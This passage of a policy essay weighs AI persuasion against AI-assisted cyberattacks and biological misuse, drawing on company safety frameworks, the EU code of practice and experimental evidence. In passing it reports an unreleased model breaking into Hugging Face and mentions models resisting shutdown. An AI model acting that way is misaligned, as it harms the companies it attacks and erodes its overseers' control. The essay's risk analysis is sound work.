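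Outside researchers have lost information too. On 13 July 2023, X cut off the data feed for a later version of the Hamilton dashboard, which tracked accounts openly run by foreign governments, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. The dashboard lost its Facebook and Instagram data on 14 August 2024, when Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on those platforms. The companies' decisions were separate from the government's, but they made outsiders more dependent on what platforms choose to publish.

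The loss also makes exaggeration harder to correct. Eady and colleagues could test claims about Russia's Twitter campaign because they had their participants' feeds and Twitter's list of Russian accounts. Without comparable data, researchers would find it much harder to prove that someone had exaggerated the effect of a new operation.

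## How much priority should AI persuasion get among AI misuse risks?

On current evidence, AI persuasion should get less priority than AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its measured effects outside experiments are small, and its worst outcomes usually take longer to develop. It still needs some dedicated work, mainly on fraud, the accuracy of chatbots, and the few companies that could slant a chatbot's answers for millions of users. OpenAI and Google already rank persuasion lower in practice, though their safety policies include no estimate of how well it works.

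### How companies and regulators rank it now

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for in new models. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion. Its highest risk level for persuasion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

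OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that persuasion did not fit the company's criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. It did not explain which of its five criteria persuasion failed. The table compares each criterion with the evidence on persuasion.

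| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route to severe harm | There is a route to a changed election, but a less direct one to mass deaths |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the harm | Experiments measure opinion change well but predict ordinary use poorly |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Possible only indirectly, for example through incitement to violence |
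| Net new | Impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Fake accounts are old, but cheap, skilled conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Opinions drift back, but election results usually stand |

The definition of severe harm probably matters most. It covers deaths, injuries and financial losses, so persuasion that only changed votes would not have qualified, even if its estimated effect were large enough to change an election result.

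In Fortune (2025), an unnamed safety researcher defended the decision, saying that persuasion was hard to test before release and more amorphous than the risk from weapons. That is a good reason not to set a strict threshold, but OpenAI didn't have to drop the subject. It has a separate list of "research categories", partly for capabilities that it cannot yet measure rigorously, and it moved nuclear risks there in the same revision but left persuasion out. Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

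Google went the other way and added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers in its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still labels this risk level exploratory. It recommends the same security against theft for manipulative models as for those that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But it argues against more expensive security for manipulative models, because the harm would arrive more slowly and society could defend itself. Google may well be right about both, but it cites no measurements for either claim.

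It has started to collect some. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study that randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers measured people's attitudes before and after, and what they then did. The study tests whether a model can manipulate study participants, so it has the same limitation as the other conversation experiments.

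The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For each risk, a company must estimate the probability and severity of harm and define measurable risk levels, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

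The code's definition of harmful manipulation highlights personalised targeting, conversations with several exchanges, and influence that people cannot detect. Research supports some of these concerns much more than others. In the experiments by Hackenburg's team, conversation was much more persuasive than a written message, but personal information added little. Covert arguments had only a small effect in everyday use.

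Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's policies in May 2026, when the company published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the EU code and a new Californian law. The framework covers the code's four risks and estimates the severity and probability of three. For the fourth, manipulation, OpenAI wrote that it was still in the early stages of developing an approach. The framework sets no risk levels for manipulation, and OpenAI prefers monitoring use after release to testing models beforehand.

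Monitoring makes sense for influence operations because a model that can write a good leaflet can also write good propaganda, and the damage depends on who uses it and how many people they reach. But monitoring does not obviously satisfy the code, which lets companies replace risk levels with other criteria only for risks outside its list of four. OpenAI may have given regulators more detail than it published. Other signatories also seem to be working out what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting about how to define realistic scenarios, such as manipulation through chatbots or widely distributed AI content.

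The category therefore came back because of the law. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves persuasion out, remained the foundation of its approach. In August 2026 it began rewriting that framework as well, but the reason was cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded its Astra model might have reached the highest cyber risk level, and that another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and accepted roughly 20 percent computing overhead to monitor its most capable models. It has announced no comparable measures for persuasion.

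The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but made no commitments about them, on the grounds that the capability was not yet understood well enough. The company's usage rules ban influence operations. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of independent experts, reviewed evidence on efficacy and found that AI-written content could change beliefs as effectively as human writing in experiments, and that real-world manipulation was documented but not widespread. That was a fair summary at the time, but it predates the experiment with elite debaters and the eight-week trial of covert persuasion.

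### What tests show about cyberattacks and biological weapons

Researchers who study cyberattacks and biological weapons also have to work out how far test results apply in the real world. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target.

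Outside the laboratory, the model that broke into Hugging Face attacked a real company's systems, although nobody had set out to misuse it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that Astra had reached the highest cyber risk level, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Cyberattacks did expensive damage even before AI could help with them. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, malware that Russia released in 2017, at about $10 billion.

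The gap between tests and practice looks wider in biology. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helped 153 novices do laboratory work. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

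That null result is less reassuring than it sounds. So few people finished that the trial would usually have missed a benefit unless it at least tripled the completion rate. People with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant. The models were from mid-2025, well behind those of late 2026.

Velez and colleagues' trial of covert persuasion was more informative about the question it tested. It ruled out an effect anywhere near as large as the open conversation's, though a smaller effect that could still decide a close vote remains possible.

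The tests in each field left out a real-world obstacle. The simulated network had no defenders, the virology questions required no laboratory skill, and the persuasion experiments paid participants for their attention. The table also compares the three risks on other points.

| Question | Persuasion | Cyberattack | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can AI do in tests? | Out-argue elite debaters | Take over a hardened network without human help | Answer laboratory questions better than most experts |
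| What has it done in practice? | Moved opinion by about one point in a covert trial | Broken into a real company by accident | No known attack that AI made possible |
| What is the worst case? | A changed government | Failure of power, hospitals or military systems | Millions of deaths |
| Is the harm reversible? | Opinions usually fade back, but a lost election stands | Backups restore systems, but stolen secrets stay stolen | No |
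| How soon would anyone notice? | Hours for a viral fake, perhaps never for its effect on votes | At once for sabotage, months for spying | Days or weeks after people fall ill |
| What defences exist? | Rival campaigns, journalists, account bans | Software fixes, monitoring, backups | Checks on DNA orders, disease surveillance, vaccines |

Biological misuse has the weakest evidence of practical effect, yet companies guard against it most carefully. At first, this looks like the double standard that Kaufmann treats as a sign of threat inflation. OpenAI says it treats a model as having crossed a risk threshold if OpenAI cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence. It has no thresholds for persuasion, so this rule does not apply there.

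The size and permanence of the worst case can justify different standards. If a company wrongly assumes that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it pays for unnecessary safeguards and inconveniences some biologists. If it wrongly assumes that the model couldn't help, millions of people could die. The consequences of the two errors are rarely so unequal for persuasion, because opponents can answer a false claim and voters can remove a government at the next election.

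That last defence fails if the winner stops holding fair elections. Average effects on voters are also weak evidence about manipulation of a single person, such as an official with authority over weapons. The EU code covers this case by including "high-stakes decision-makers" in its definition. So persuasion could contribute to a catastrophe, but only in combination with many other events, whereas a dangerous pathogen can spread without anyone else's cooperation.

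### Spending less on persuasion

The argument for lowering the priority of persuasion has four premises:

1. Money and skilled staff are limited, so work on one AI risk comes at the expense of another.
2. They should go where they prevent the most harm.
3. AI persuasion changes few votes in ordinary use.
4. AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could do much more damage.

The premise about votes is well supported for posts, advertisements and passing remarks by a chatbot, and recent operations fit it too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel, that published copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two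 groups of accounts, probably Chinese, one of which blamed data centres for families' electricity bills.

Lowering the priority of persuasion might free few resources for work on the other risks, which weakens the premise about limited resources. People who track fake accounts can't easily switch to screening DNA orders, and an investigations team costs far less than a fifth of a company's computing power.

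A more serious objection is that the effects may be small because companies shut the operations down. OpenAI banned the Russian and Chinese accounts, and X suspended the account that accused James Talarico. This objection has some force for operations that need months to build an audience. But it can't explain why field experiments on ordinary campaigning also found effects close to zero, since nobody removed those messages. The objection is a reason to keep investigating influence operations, but it doesn't show that persuasion deserves as much attention as cyberattacks.

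### Keeping it near the top

People who want AI persuasion to get high priority can point out that newer models have proved more persuasive than older ones, and that the best now beat international debaters. A few companies supply most of the chatbots that Americans use, so anyone who controlled one of those products would already have a large audience. They also argue that safeguards take time to build, so companies should start before they have proof of harm.

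The worry about control has a precedent in Grok's remarks about a "white genocide", which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Google's framework treats misuse by its own staff as a risk that background checks and access restrictions already deal with. Those measures may stop a rogue employee, but they would not stop an order from the company's leaders or from a government with leverage over them.

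Velez and colleagues tested almost exactly this scenario and found a very small effect. The trial weakens the case for alarm, but even a tiny effect can change many votes when a product has tens of millions of users.

The harder objection is to the remedy these frameworks usually attach to a high-priority risk, which is to test a model before release and restrict it if it is too capable. Such a test cannot reveal instructions that a company adds later. It would also flag a model for being good at explaining things, because chatbots persuade largely by giving people more information. If the danger lies in who controls a chatbot, outsiders need to see its hidden instructions and a record of changes to them. The EU code partly meets this need by requiring signatories to give regulators the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. But the code is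 voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

So the concentration of chatbots in a few companies is a good reason to inspect those companies, but a much weaker reason to adopt a persuasion threshold like the one OpenAI abandoned.

### Moving the effort from votes to fraud, trust and accuracy

Another option is to keep spending on persuasion about the same but shift it to other harms, such as fraud. A political campaign needs to change thousands of minds before it gains anything, whereas a fraudster profits from each victim. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. AI can persuade people to part with money, at least for a good cause. In the Save the Children experiment, it raised far more than professional canvassers did.

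Accuracy matters because most people who ask a chatbot about an election want facts, and chatbots still fail to debunk some false stories. Companies can measure and reduce that failure rate without knowing how many votes it affects. They can also do this for chatbot answers that give the wrong polling hours, which could keep someone from voting even if nobody intended to mislead them.

Protecting trust is a less convincing goal, even though people often call lost trust the real harm of influence operations. There is no agreed measure of how much an operation has damaged trust, so a programme to protect it would be even harder to evaluate than one to protect votes. Campaigns to warn the public may also do some damage to trust.

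The case for prioritizing fraud can also overstate AI's effect. The FBI's $16.6 billion total includes every kind of reported internet crime, and nobody knows what share involved AI or would have failed without it. Quoting that total as the cost of AI fraud would be the same mistake as quoting 126 million Facebook users as the number Russia influenced. Banks and police already work on fraud, and AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products accurate, so extra public money might add less than the size of the problem suggests.

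A complete switch would also neglect the rare case in which covert persuasion changes who governs a country. But redirecting most of the effort is easier to defend than a general cut or increase. Work on fraud and accuracy is useful even if AI is poor at changing votes. Outside inspection of chatbots' instructions would address most of what that work misses, and would also help against hidden advertising and other manipulation.

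### How one estimate can move a budget

Suppose that a foundation has $100 million to divide among AI persuasion, cyberattacks and biological misuse. All the numbers in this example are invented. The foundation expects cyberattacks to cause 50 units of harm and biological misuse 40. It expects persuasion to cause 10 units for every percentage point by which AI shifts votes. It also believes that each doubling of spending on a risk prevents a tenth of that risk's harm. Under that assumption, the best division is in proportion to harm:

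share of budget = expected harm from the risk / expected harm from all three

If the true effect is one point, persuasion causes a tenth of the harm and should get $10 million. The table shows what happens when the foundation uses a different estimate. The last column gives the extra harm compared with the best division of the same money.

| True effect (points) | Assumed effect (points) | Persuasion | Cyberattacks | Biological misuse | Extra harm (units) |
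|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10m | $50m | $40m | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | $53m | $26m | $21m | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | $1m | $55m | $44m | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1 | $10m | $50m | $40m | 15.6 |

A tenfold exaggeration makes persuasion the largest item in the budget and nearly halves the money for the other two risks. An analyst could easily make this mistake, even while describing both experiments accurately, by treating the effect of an open, paid conversation as the effect of everyday use. The two effects differed by a factor of at least ten in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

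Understating the effect by the same factor does only a third as much damage in this example, because a small risk gets little funding that could be cut. In the last row, where AI really shifts votes by ten points but the foundation assumes one, the extra harm is more than twice the harm from exaggeration. Which error is worse therefore depends on the actual size of the effect, which is disputed.

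The model is crude in assuming that harm rises steadily with the size of the effect, because an election is either won or lost. In a country where most elections are close, a small effect could do most of the damage of a large one, and the foundation would need a different formula.

### When a study is worth more than a response

Better measurement is worth paying for when different results would lead to different decisions. Suppose the foundation puts a 90 percent chance on an effect of one point and a 10 percent chance on an effect of ten. The average is 1.9 points, so without further evidence the foundation should give persuasion about $17 million. That is too much if the effect is one point and far too little if it is ten. A study that settled the question before the foundation spent its money would reduce expected harm by about 1.2 units. Taking $7 million from the budget would increase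 expected harm by roughly the same amount, so the study is worth buying for anything less than about $7 million.

It might cost much less. To tell an effect of one point from an effect of ten, researchers need to detect a difference of nine points. That takes about 480 people in each group if voters split evenly, according to the formula for the minimum detectable effect. Telling one point from half a point would take about 157,000 people in each group and, in this example, would change the answer by only about $5 million. Funders should therefore pay for studies that can tell apart estimates that differ tenfold, and be sceptical of expensive attempts to refine an estimate that everyone agrees is small.

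The trial by Velez and colleagues did much of this for an ordinary chatbot that slips in occasional remarks about an economic policy. It did not test cases where the effects could be larger, such as a model trained to persuade or a companion that someone has trusted for a year. It makes sense to measure those effects before restricting such systems, since restrictions would have serious drawbacks and we can only guess at the size of the problem.

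Some responses to AI misuse shouldn't wait for studies of its effects. Banning accounts that impersonate real people takes few resources and is justified at any plausible effect on votes, so no study would change the decision. Safeguards against biological weapons shouldn't wait for a trial to find a significant effect either, because the decisive evidence might be an outbreak. A result that arrives after an election is also too late to protect that election, though it may help with the next one.

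Much of the missing information concerns exposure, and AI companies already hold it. At a meeting on 17 July, the EU's AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with data on how people use models, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The companies would not need experiments to publish counts of how often users discuss politics and how often a chatbot argues for one side. These counts would not show whether anyone changed their mind, but exposure was the most uncertain input in the estimate of how many votes a persuasive chatbot could change.
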